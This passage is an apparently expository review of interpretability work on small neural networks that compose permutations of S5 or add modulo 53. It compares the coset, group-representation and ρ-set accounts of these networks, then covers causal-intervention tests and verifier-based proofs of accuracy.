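The matrices of ρ preserve lengths, so the dot product of Tₖ with ρ(w)Tₖ is at most the squared length of Tₖ, with equality only when ρ(w) fixes Tₖ. Every term is therefore largest when w is the identity. If all the gaps are positive, any other w that reaches the same total must fix every Tₖ, and hence every vector in the set. Since these vectors span the space, ρ(w) must be the identity matrix. In a faithful irrep, only the identity element has this matrix, so the correct answer is the only maximum.

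In the S3 example, both gaps are 1, T₁ = b₁, and T₂ = b₁ + b₂ = −b₃. Apart from a constant, the logit is the number of labels among 1 and 3 that w leaves in place.

### From fitted matrices to clusters of vectors

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, an earlier version of the same paper, describe how they found this structure. They began with the observation of Chughtai and colleagues that each neuron uses one irrep. For each neuron they identified the irrep whose block contained nearly all of the variance in its weights, then used least squares to find the coefficients:

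```
l(x) ≈ tr(ρ(x)A)      r(y) ≈ tr(ρ(y)B)      u(z) ≈ tr(ρ(z)C)
```

For the standard irrep, each fit has 16 unknown coefficients and 120 data points. The rest of the work was searching for patterns in A, B and C.

They guessed that C would be a positive multiple of BA, by analogy with a circuit that Yip and others had described for modular addition, and found that it was when they checked the weights. A and B are about equally large. All three matrices have rank close to one, so A = abᵀ and B = cdᵀ up to scale, for some vectors a, b, c and d.

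Comparing these vectors showed that d is approximately equal to a within each neuron, and that a is approximately the same for all neurons with the same irrep. K-means clustering grouped the remaining vectors, b and c, into a few tight clusters, and the clusters for c were the negatives of those for b. Writing c as −b′ gives the formulas for the left and right weights, and the relation between C and BA then gives the output weight, including its minus sign.

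The clusters for b and b′ varied independently, so every combination occurred. In some networks this was true only within separate groups of clusters, each of which formed its own ρ-set. Multiplying any cluster centre by any matrix of ρ gave approximately another cluster centre. Co-author Jacob Drori had predicted that the vectors would form a ρ-set and had noticed that b and b′ vary independently, which led to the double sum.

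This description is much shorter than the previous two. The 25 neurons of a standard circuit have 9,000 weights. Because the neurons are irrep-sparse, 1,200 coefficients are enough to describe them. Once the ρ-set is known, the four coordinates of a and one overall strength are enough to specify the exact circuit.

Wu and colleagues also built an idealised copy of each network, with weights that follow the formulas exactly. For every network that fit their account, the copy had a lower loss than the original. The parts of the weights that the formulas leave out therefore did not reduce these networks' loss overall.

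### When the two properties imply a ρ-set

Wu and colleagues call a function f a projected ρ-set if f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b for fixed vectors a and b, where the stabiliser of b contains more than the identity. They state that a function has this form exactly when it is both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated. Both conditions are needed, since the standard character is irrep-sparse but not coset-concentrated, and the indicator function of a coset can be coset-concentrated without being irrep-sparse.

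One direction follows from the definitions. Expanding aᵀρ(g)b gives a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so f is irrep-sparse. If h is in the stabiliser H of b, then ρ(gh)b = ρ(g)ρ(h)b = ρ(g)b, so f(gh) = f(g) and f is constant on the left cosets of H. Exchanging the roles of a and b gives the same result for right cosets.

Conversely, suppose f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) and f is constant on the left cosets of a subgroup H. Averaging f(gh) over all h in H doesn't change f, but it replaces A with ΠA, where Π is the average of the matrices ρ(h) and projects onto the vectors that H fixes. For an irrep of S5, the entries of ρ are linearly independent functions, so f determines A uniquely and A = ΠA. H therefore fixes every column of A. If the vectors that H fixes form a line spanned by b, then A = baᵀ for some vector a, and f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b.

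The published proof assumes this last condition without stating it, and the equivalence fails when the fixed vectors form a larger space. For example, let H be the six permutations of S5 that rearrange 1, 2 and 3 and leave 4 and 5 in place, and define

```
f(g)  =  [g sends 4 to 1] + [g sends 5 to 2] − 2/5
```

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This function lies in the standard irrep's block, and it is constant on the right cosets of H because it depends only on where g sends 4 and 5. But its coefficient matrix has rank two, so it cannot have the form aᵀρ(g)b.

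The gap matters little for the networks, because Wu and colleagues measured the rank directly and found it close to one. If A is also required to have rank one, the equivalence holds for all irreps of S5. If A = baᵀ, then A = ΠA implies that H leaves b fixed. Without this requirement, among the subgroups of S5 with at least six elements, only the one in this example and its conjugates allow an exception, and only for the standard irrep.

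### How many neurons each irrep needs

The account also offers an explanation for why networks learn the standard irrep more often than the sign-standard irrep, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the ρ-set, and the smallest ρ-sets for the two irreps differ in size.

In the sign-standard irrep, an odd permutation permutes the five vectors of the standard irrep and also negates them. A ρ-set that contains b₁ must therefore also contain −b₁, which doubles its size to ten. The sign-standard irrep needs 10² = 100 of the 128 neurons in each network, compared with 5² = 25 for the standard irrep.

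| Irrep | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Stabiliser of one vector | Neurons for all pairs | Frequency in 50 networks of Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 2 | A5 | 4, or 2 with a bias | among the two most common |
| standard | 4 | 5 | H₁ | 25 | among the two most common |
| 5d-0 | 5 | 6 | F₂₀ | 36 | less common |
| sign-standard | 4 | 10 | even permutations that fix 1 | 100 | less common |
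| 5d-1 | 5 | 10 | permutations that fix or swap 4 and 5 | 100 | less common |
| 6d | 6 | 20 | a subgroup with six elements | 400 | never |

(The paper gives 12 as the size of the smallest set for 5d-1. The stabiliser it lists has 12 elements, so the set has 120/12 = 10.)

Wu and colleagues say that ranking the irreps by the size of their smallest ρ-sets gives the same order as ranking them by frequency. The match is good at the extremes, since the sign and standard irreps need the fewest neurons and are the most common, while a complete circuit for the 6d irrep wouldn't fit in the network. It is weak for the irreps in between. The circuit for 5d-0 needs about a third as many neurons as those for 5d-1 and the sign-standard irrep, yet the three appeared about equally often.

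Network width made no noticeable difference to the irreps learned, which is also hard to reconcile with a simple limit on space. A network with 32 neurons has room for complete sign and standard circuits but not for any of the others, while one with 256 neurons has room for several combinations. The neuron count predicts the frequencies better than dimension does, but it doesn't fully explain them.

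### Do the earlier accounts describe one computation?

The earlier version of the paper claimed to unify the explanations given by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues. In the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, the abstract calls the work a step towards unifying them, but the conclusion still uses the stronger wording.

The weaker claim, that irrep sparsity and coset concentration are two properties of the same neurons, is easier to defend because the ρ-set formulas imply both. But GCR and the coset circuit are also proposals about how a network combines its neurons to find a product, and one of these proposals holds up better than the other.

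The coset neuron is almost unchanged in the ρ-set account. The design with 25 single neurons that all use the same five values is the ρ-set circuit for the standard irrep, up to a constant in the output weights. Wu and colleagues add three conditions to the coset account: the neurons share a, all pairs have equal strength, and b and b′ also determine the output weights. These conditions specify the relations between neurons that the coset account lacked.

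The ρ-set account drops GCR's central step, the matrix multiplication, but keeps a modified form of its last step. The logit is still a fixed weighted sum of the entries of one representation matrix, ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹). The weights come from a and the ρ-set, whereas the trace in GCR gives weight 1 to each diagonal entry and 0 to the rest.

The Fields Institute's *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks* proposes a different unification. It describes the conflicting circuits as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

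The ρ-set account is incomplete. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks trained on S5. In many of the others, either *a* varies between neurons or some pairs of vectors have no neuron. Yet all 100 networks are both irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated. Networks whose individual neurons have both properties can therefore combine those neurons differently, so the two properties do not fully describe the algorithm.

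The main network of Chughtai and colleagues may also depart from the account, because its logits fit the standard character more closely than they could if its standard neurons all shared one vector a. The network has 119 standard neurons, enough for four complete circuits, each with its own a, and such a network would still be bi-equivariant. The neurons could also mix several vectors within one circuit, which would generally break the symmetry. The published measurements aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

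## Causal interventions and a control that has no subgroups

Most of the evidence so far comes from patterns in trained weights, and the three accounts describe many of the same patterns. In an intervention, a researcher instead changes a value inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm requires. Stander and colleagues relied heavily on interventions and wrote that only these made them confident of their mechanism. Wu and colleagues then ran the same tests on networks that cannot use cosets and got the same pattern of results.

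### An algorithm as a causal model

To test an algorithm this way, researchers first write it as a causal model, a list of variables with a rule for calculating each from earlier ones. For each intermediate variable, they specify which part of the network holds it and how to read its value there. They then set one of these variables to a new value in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, the two outputs agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that every computational explanation involves such a causal reading, at least implicitly.

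For inputs x and y, the three accounts have these intermediate variables:

| Account | Variables that depend on one input | Variable that depends on both | Where the network would hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCR | the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) | the matrix ρ(xy) | embeddings, then the neurons' outputs |
| Coset circuit | for each neuron, the right coset of H that contains x and the left coset of K that contains y | whether xy is in the neuron's coset | the neuron's left and right weights, then its output |
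| ρ-set circuit | for each neuron, the vectors ρ(x⁻¹)b and ρ(y)b′ | the difference between their dot products with a | the neuron's left and right weights, then its pre-activation |

A ρ-set has exactly one vector for each coset of the stabiliser, so the coset labels and the vectors contain the same information. An intervention that changes only these labels therefore cannot distinguish the coset account from the ρ-set account.

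### The tests on S5 and on addition modulo 53

Stander and colleagues made four kinds of change to their 128 S5 networks. They first exchanged the left and right embeddings. In a coset circuit, the left embedding encodes right cosets and the right embedding encodes left cosets, so the network should fail after the exchange. They then reversed the sign of one embedding or of both. When a product is in a neuron's coset, the neuron's left and right weights cancel, and they still cancel if both change sign, but not if only one does.

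The next change replaced the ReLU with the absolute value. A single coset neuron misses about half of the products outside its coset, but the absolute value makes it an exact detector, so the loss should fall. The last change added random noise. If a neuron's zero output depends on a pre-activation near zero, noise that raises values should harm performance more than noise that lowers them.

All of these predictions held. Wu and colleagues then repeated the tests on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are the identity and the whole group. Their cosets are single numbers or the entire group, which leaves nothing for a coset circuit to use.

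| Change to the network | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| exchange the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
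| replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| add noise with mean 0 and spread 0.1 | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| add noise with mean 0 and spread 1 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| add noise with mean 1 and spread 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| add noise with mean −1 and spread 1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

A uniform guess modulo 53 would have an accuracy of 1.9% and a loss of 3.97, compared with 0.8% and 4.79 on S5. Wu and colleagues trained their networks for fewer steps, so the starting loss is higher and the effect sizes are hard to compare. The effects go in the same direction throughout, and upward noise again does more damage.

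### Why networks without cosets pass

The embedding exchange fails for a reason unrelated to cosets. Each embedding and its half of the linear layer adapt to each other during training, and the exchange sends each embedding's vectors through the wrong half. This would disrupt almost any network of this design, even on addition, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Exchanging the finished left and right weights instead would have the same effect as reversing the inputs. The network would then output yx, which is always correct modulo 53 and correct for 7/120 (5.8%) of the pairs in S5. The measured 3.85% and 1% are far from these values.

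The sign reversals don't favour cosets over matrices either. If a network multiplied matrices, replacing ρ(x) with −ρ(x) would turn the product into −ρ(xy) and reverse the sign of every character score. The correct answer would then rank last instead of first, so accuracy would be 0% rather than chance. Negating both ρ(x) and ρ(y) would leave the product unchanged. GCR therefore predicts the results of all three sign tests.

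The coset circuit produces the same result through a different mechanism. With exact detectors and the evenly spaced values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the correct answer normally has no penalty. If the left weights change sign, numbers that used to cancel are added instead, and the correct answer's penalty becomes 8 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 8 = 24. No candidate can have a larger penalty, and at least one has no penalty.

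The networks trained on addition have a similar form of cancellation. Wu and colleagues describe their neurons with a formula from the earlier work of Yip and others. Let x, y and z now stand for the angles that represent the two inputs and a candidate answer at one frequency. A neuron with phase φ has

```
left weight cos(x + φ)      right weight cos(y + φ)      output weight cos(z + 2φ)

pre-activation  =  2 · cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2 + φ)
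```

The pre-activation is zero when x + y equals 180° − 2φ, and this is also the angle at which the output weight has its lowest value, −1. The neuron is therefore silent for one value of the sum, and when it fires it lowers the scores of candidates near that value. A coset neuron does the same thing with a coset in place of an angle. (The pre-activation is also zero when x and y are half a turn apart, and the network needs several frequencies to compensate for this.)

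Reversing both signs is the same as adding 180° to φ. This leaves the output weight unchanged, so the reversal only exchanges neurons within the family. Reversing one sign replaces cos((x − y)/2) with a sine and shifts the sum by half a turn. The contribution to each candidate's score, averaged over all phases, changes from a positive multiple of cos(x + y − z) to a negative multiple, so the correct answer again gets the lowest score.

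The interventions therefore test whether a neuron's two weights cancel for certain products. The coset account also requires each weight to be the same for all members of a coset, and none of the interventions tests this.

The noise results also have a simple explanation that doesn't involve cosets. If the noise enters before the ReLU, an upward shift keeps more neurons active, so more of the noise reaches the logits. This should happen in any network whose pre-activations lie on both sides of zero.

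### The absolute value

Stander and colleagues considered the improvement from replacing ReLU with the absolute value very strange and not predicted by GCR, and they listed it as evidence against GCR. Wu and colleagues explain the improvement by writing ReLU(t) as t/2 + |t|/2.

In the ρ-set circuit, the t/2 terms cancel in the sum over all neurons. Each term is the output weight bᵀρ(z)b′ times half the pre-activation, which is the sum of a number that depends on b and x and another that depends on b′ and y. For a fixed b, the first number is constant as b′ runs through the ρ-set, and its contribution cancels because the vectors b′, and therefore the output weights, sum to zero. The second number's contribution cancels in the same way for a fixed b′. Only the |t|/2 terms remain, so replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles the circuit's logits. This increases the margins and lowers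 the loss in a network that already answers correctly. In the networks trained on addition, the t/2 terms cancel because the output weights go through two full cycles as φ goes through one.

The effect follows from the network's design alone, without the ρ-set formulas. The t/2 terms and the output bias, like the logits of a network with no ReLU, have the same total over all input pairs for the correct answer xy as for any wrong answer xyc. The average margin between xy and xyc therefore comes entirely from the |t|/2 terms, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value exactly doubles it in every network with this design, for every group.

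The size of the drop on S5 fits this explanation. If n wrong answers share the narrowest margin, a small loss L is about n·e^(−margin), so doubling the margin changes the loss to about L²/n. Squaring 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ gives 3.9 × 10⁻¹², and dividing that by an n of about 10 gives the reported loss. This is only a rough check, because both losses are averages over 128 networks.

Doubling every margin would not change any answers, yet accuracy modulo 53 rose from 99.55% to 99.88%. The t/2 terms or the bias must have been causing a few errors, a small departure from the ideal circuits. The improvement is not evidence against GCR, because a matrix multiplication carried out by one ReLU layer would also have to come from the |t|/2 terms.

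### What passing the tests is worth

If reversing both signs had ruined the S5 networks, or reversing one had made no difference, the tests would have ruled out the coset account's proposed cancellation as the mechanism. Passing these tests gives little reason to prefer cosets to a rival account, because networks without cosets also pass and GCR predicts several of the same results. Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it. They regard guarantees of accuracy as a complement to such tests.

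This weakness comes from the choice of interventions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Stander and colleagues derived predictions from their own account but did not work out what a different mechanism would do under the same interventions. The tests that removed neurons have the same limitation.

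The control rules out exact cosets, but a defender of the coset account could argue that a neuron in a network trained on addition responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers whose angles lie close together. The tests would then have found a mechanism that both kinds of network share. This reading is reasonable, but it replaces subgroups with a broader idea, and Stander and colleagues claimed that the networks discover the group's true subgroups.

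### Copying values from one run into another

The interchange intervention is a more specific test. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the value of one intermediate variable from the first run, the donor, into the second, the recipient. The algorithm determines what the output should then be, which is often an answer that neither original run gave. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

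In these networks, copying all the left weights would be uninformative because they depend only on x, so the result would be an ordinary run with the donor's left input. But the coset account predicts what happens when one copies only some of them.

Suppose a network has sign neurons and a full set of neurons for the standard irrep. The recipient's inputs are 12345 and 13245, whose product is 13245. The donor has left input 21453 and the same right input, which gives 31452. The intervention replaces the recipient's left weights with the donor's in the sign neurons and in the neurons built on H₁ and H₂. The H₁ and H₂ neurons record where the left input sends labels 1 and 2. The donor's left input swaps these two labels, while the recipient's leaves 3, 4 and 5 in place. The hidden layer is then in the same state as in a run on 21345 and 13245, so the answer should be 31245.

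GCR alone gives no reason to expect this third answer. It allows each neuron to use any combination of matrix entries, so there may be no neurons that respond only to labels 1 and 2. Addition modulo 53 has no counterpart to these groups of neurons. But the test would not distinguish the coset account from the ρ-set account, and if the weights are constant on the relevant cosets, its result would follow from them. In a network with only one nonlinear step, an interchange intervention can reveal little that can't be learned from the weights.

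None of the three papers reports an interchange intervention, and no later work appears to have run one on these one-hidden-layer group networks. Recent extensions to multiplication also rely on other evidence. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) studies a transformer that multiplies modulo 113 and finds that 96.9% of its neurons concentrate on a single frequency once the numbers are reordered so that multiplication becomes addition. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) extends GCR to moduli where some numbers have no inverse, and supports the extension with patterns in the weights, attention and logits.

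The closest experiments are on transformers that compose many permutations in a row. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences from S3 and S5. They changed the first permutation in a sequence, then copied internal states from the original run into the altered one and checked whether the original answer returned. They predicted which layers and positions would restore the answer under each of four algorithms. The models used one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring blocks of permutations, doubling the block length at each layer. Others first computed whether the overall product was even or odd, then found the rest by combining blocks. Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models composed the sequence one permutation at a time.

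These tests discriminate better than those on S5 because the rival algorithms predict visibly different patterns. But each algorithm treats the product of two permutations as a single step, and GCR and the coset account describe that step differently.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) obtained the kind of third answer described above. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on chains of relations between entities. In one of their two designs, they copied the donor's state at the answer position into the recipient, and the model then applied the recipient's next relation to the donor's entity.

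### Several algorithms can pass perfectly

Even perfect interchange accuracy doesn't establish that an algorithm is the only correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for an extensive search. They tested two different algorithms made of logic gates and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to match the algorithms' variables to neurons, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The number of explanations increased in larger networks and decreased when networks were trained on several logic gates at once.

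The problem gets worse if any mapping between a network's internal states and an algorithm's variables is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a mapping can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that solves it. One assumption is that the network's internal states preserve all the information in the input, so the mapping can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. They also achieved 100% interchange accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised models that could not do the task. A good score is therefore informative only if the mapping is simple. For example, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) restricts it to a rotation of the network's internal states. The coset and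 ρ-set accounts are more restrictive, because they assign specific variables to individual neurons. This rules out mappings that do the computation themselves, but the XOR results show that several algorithms can fit even when the mapping is simple.

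## Turning each explanation into a proof of accuracy

If an explanation of a network is right, it should make the network's accuracy easier to check. Running an S5 network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed grading explanations by how far they improve on this exhaustive testing. They turn an explanation into a proof that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. A good explanation should give a short proof that this share is high. Wu and colleagues used this method to compare the coset account with their own.

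### Verifiers, soundness and vacuous bounds

The proofs come from a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation in a fixed format and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The verifier must be sound, meaning that its bound never exceeds the true accuracy, even when the explanation is false. The proof of a bound consists of a record of the verifier's steps on the network and an argument that the verifier is sound, so a faster verifier gives a shorter proof.

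Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that returns 0% for every network is sound, but its bound is vacuous. Exhaustive testing is also sound and gives the best possible bound, but it is slow. In the podcast interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (AXRP, 2025), Gross points out that running a network on half of its inputs can prove an accuracy of up to 50% in half the time. To show any understanding, an explanation has to give a better trade-off between the bound and the running time.

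Gross and colleagues first tried the method on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Exhaustive testing takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. Because the network's computation splits into three separate paths, one verifier needs to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than exhaustive testing, and its lower bound on accuracy averages 95.3%. A verifier that relies on much more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations, but its bound averages only 70.2%. For a fixed amount of computation, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks whose weights matched the explanation more closely.

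### From an explanation to a bound

The verifiers that Wu and colleagues built for group composition all have the same four steps:

1. Build an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one.
3. For each pair, find an upper bound on the distance between the two networks, meaning the amount by which their differences could reduce that margin.
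4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance.

The real network must answer these pairs correctly. Suppose the idealised network has a margin of 10 on some pair. If the real network's logit is at most 3 lower for the correct answer and at most 4 higher for any wrong one, the correct answer still leads by at least 3. A false explanation leads to an idealised network that has small margins or is far from the real one, so it lowers the accuracy bound but can't raise it above the real network's true accuracy.

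Done directly, steps 2 and 3 each take as much computation as exhaustive testing, so the explanation saves nothing. Let m be the number of neurons and |G| the number of group elements. Exhaustive testing combines m neurons with |G| candidate answers for each of |G|² pairs of inputs, so the number of multiplications grows as m|G|³. For S5 and 128 neurons, this is about 221 million. With a shortcut for each step, the number grows as m|G|², which is about 1.8 million for the same network.

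The ρ-set verifier uses bi-equivariance as its shortcut for step 2. An exact ρ-set circuit has the same margin on every pair of inputs, so one forward pass of the idealised network on a single pair gives the margin for all 14,400 and takes only m|G| time. The verifier must first confirm that the idealised network is bi-equivariant by checking that the vectors listed in the explanation form a ρ-set, that all neurons in a circuit share the vector a, and that every ordered pair of vectors has the same total strength. The sign neurons have a similar check. Confirming the ρ-set means applying every matrix to every vector, but this still stays within m|G|² time because a complete circuit has at least as many neurons as the square of the number of vectors.

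Bi-equivariance doesn't help with step 3, because the real network has the property only approximately. The verifier still has to look at every pair of inputs, but it can avoid combining every pair with every candidate. Apart from the bias, a candidate's logit is the dot product of two lists of 128 numbers. One is the list of neuron outputs, h, which depends only on the inputs, and the other is the list of output weights, u(z), which depends only on the candidate. If a tilde marks the idealised network, then

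```
|f(z) − f̃(z)|  ≤  ‖u(z) − ũ(z)‖ · ‖h‖  +  ‖ũ(z)‖ · ‖h − h̃‖  +  |w_b(z) − w̃_b(z)|
```

where double bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. The formula relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The verifier finds the largest value of each factor that depends on z once, and it calculates the two lengths involving h once for each pair. No calculation involves x, y and every z together, so the cost is m|G|². The change in the correct answer's own logit needs no such bound, since there is only one correct answer per pair and the verifier can calculate the change exactly.

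This shortcut makes the bound loose. A dot product equals the product of the lengths only when the two vectors point in the same direction, so the bound has to cover the case where the errors of all 128 neurons favour the same wrong answer. In practice, many of these errors should cancel. An explanation therefore has to match the weights closely before the verifier can guarantee anything.

### How the coset verifier loses its margin

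The explanation given to the coset verifier assigns each neuron a subgroup and a coset. Wu and colleagues chose the largest subgroup whose cosets explained more than 99% of the variance in the neuron's weights. To build the idealised network, the verifier replaces each input weight with the average over its coset. It gives each neuron one output weight for all candidates outside its coset, lowers any weight inside the coset that is above this value, and sets the output bias to zero. These choices follow the conditions under which Wu and colleagues had proved that a coset circuit answers every pair correctly.

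The conditions do not make the idealised network bi-equivariant, so one forward pass is not enough. For each coset, the verifier finds the lowest total output that the coset's neurons can have when the product lies outside the coset. It then calculates the margin as if the neurons of every coset were at their lowest total output at once.

This assumption is too pessimistic for the design with 25 single neurons that share the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The design answers every pair correctly, but each neuron outputs zero, its lowest output, for half of the products outside its coset. The coset verifier therefore computes a margin of zero and returns a bound of 0%. For the same network, the ρ-set verifier computes a margin of 2 and a distance of zero, and returns a bound of 100%. The coset verifier cannot use the fact that the neurons share their values, because the coset account doesn't include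 it.

The idealised coset networks that Wu and colleagues built from trained weights had margins above zero, but their distances from the trained networks were much larger. Part of this distance arises because the idealised network has no bias, which adds the gap between the trained network's highest and lowest bias for every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues therefore trained networks without a bias for the coset verifier, but its bounds were still vacuous. In these networks the missing term is in the output weights, so the weights outside a coset vary with the candidate's parity. Replacing them with a single average again moves the idealised network away from the real one.

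### Results on 100 networks

The table compares the methods on the 100 S5 networks of Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Networks | Average accuracy bound | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| exhaustive testing | all 100 | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| coset verifier | all 100 | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set verifier | all 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set verifier | the 55 that fit the account | 91.7% | not reported separately |

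The coset verifier returned 0% for every network. The ρ-set verifier returned at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for most of the others. The averages imply that another 45 networks, which don't fit the account, averaged close to 0%, and that the remaining ten, which do fit it, averaged between 54% and 77%.

The baseline Gross describes is exhaustive testing, which in 0.75 seconds would check about a third of the pairs and so prove an accuracy of about 34%. The ρ-set verifier proves a much higher accuracy than this on networks that fit the ρ-set account, and a lower one on networks that don't.

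For S5, the verifier is only about three times as fast as exhaustive testing, although |G|³ is 120 times |G|². These formulas show how running time grows with the size of the group, but they leave out fixed overheads and the number of separate steps, which matter when the calculation takes about a second. The verifier's advantage should grow for larger groups.

The times also exclude the work of finding the explanation. The clustering step that identifies the ρ-sets is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. This is legitimate because the method is sound, so no explanation can push the bound above the true accuracy. Testing every pair is still the better way to find out only how accurate an S5 network is. The faster check is useful for measuring how much of the network the explanation captures.

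A high accuracy bound can also come with a poor bound on the loss. Any positive margin proves that an answer is correct, but a margin barely above zero shows only that the loss on that pair is below that of a uniform guess. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting the verifier to bound the loss, but neither gave meaningful results.

### The networks that no account explains

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many depart from the ρ-set account in one of two ways.

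In some networks, *a* varies from neuron to neuron, so the margin may differ from one pair of inputs to the next. These networks have higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training left them in a poor local minimum. Even so, the different versions of *a* within a network all lie in a two-dimensional subspace. Wu and colleagues do not know how these networks work.

In other networks, some pairs of vectors from the ρ-set have no corresponding neuron, so terms are missing from the double sum. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum, much like numerical integration approximates the area under a curve with a limited number of rectangles.

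*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea, using transformers trained on addition modulo 59. For each frequency, the neurons' phases are spread roughly evenly around a circle, so the neurons' contributions act like rectangles whose total area approximates an integral over all phases. This integral is proportional to the Fourier algorithm's cosine score. In the main network, the approximation was off by only 3% to 5%. Without running every input, in a time proportional to the number of weights, Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error was below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel. No one has done a similar calculation for the S5 networks with missing pairs.

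Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. Wu and colleagues could not explain 48% of their networks trained on S4 or 78% of those trained on A5, compared with 45% on S5. In one A5 network they found an icosahedron, which needs 12² = 144 neurons for a complete circuit. They gave the A5 networks 256 neurons and weaker weight decay to encourage complete circuits, but this made no significant difference. The verifier still gave non-vacuous bounds for some S4 and A5 networks.

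These failures also count in favour of the method. All 100 S5 networks are irrep-sparse and coset-concentrated, so checking for these properties would not have revealed a problem. Wu and colleagues discovered that they didn't understand some of the networks only when they could not prove anything about them.

### What a vacuous bound shows

A bound close to the true accuracy is strong evidence for an explanation, because a sound verifier can't produce one by luck. But Wu and colleagues warn that a weak bound doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Stander and colleagues described their circuit in words and examples, so building a verifier from that description required choosing an idealised network and a way to bound its margin. A poor choice of either can make the bound vacuous even if the explanation is largely right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions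 may have been stronger than necessary.

The treatment of the bias shows how much such choices can matter. The verifier could have copied the real bias into the idealised network and included the exact difference in bias between each pair of candidates in the margin. This would still be sound and would take little extra computation. Candidates of the same parity have nearly the same bias, so it would hardly affect the comparison between them. The verifier instead removes the bias, which adds the bias's full range to every distance. The vacuous bounds for networks without a bias suggest that changing this alone would not give the coset verifier useful bounds, but they don't rule out a better design.

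The difficulty with the margin is harder to attribute to the translation. Without a rule that relates the values in different neurons, a verifier can either assume the worst combination or check every pair of inputs, which takes as much computation as exhaustive testing. The ρ-set account supplies such a rule, but the coset account does not. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence about whether neurons detect cosets, which can be seen directly in the weights. It is better evidence that the coset account omits something needed to explain why the answers are correct.

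Wu and colleagues do not describe a verifier for GCR. Such a verifier could remove everything outside each neuron's irrep, but GCR does not explain the ReLU step, so it offers no shortcut for calculating the idealised network's margin.

### Proofs for larger networks

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation of a network's mechanism, since they measure the explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. So far, the method has worked mainly on small networks with simple tasks. Gross and colleagues identified small errors with no known structure as the main obstacle. These errors may cancel when a network runs, but a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they add up, and this worst-case error grows with each part of the network it passes through. The S5 networks avoid most of this problem because they have only one nonlinear step.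 In the AXRP interview, Gross mentions projects that fine-tune networks to suppress this noise and make proofs possible.

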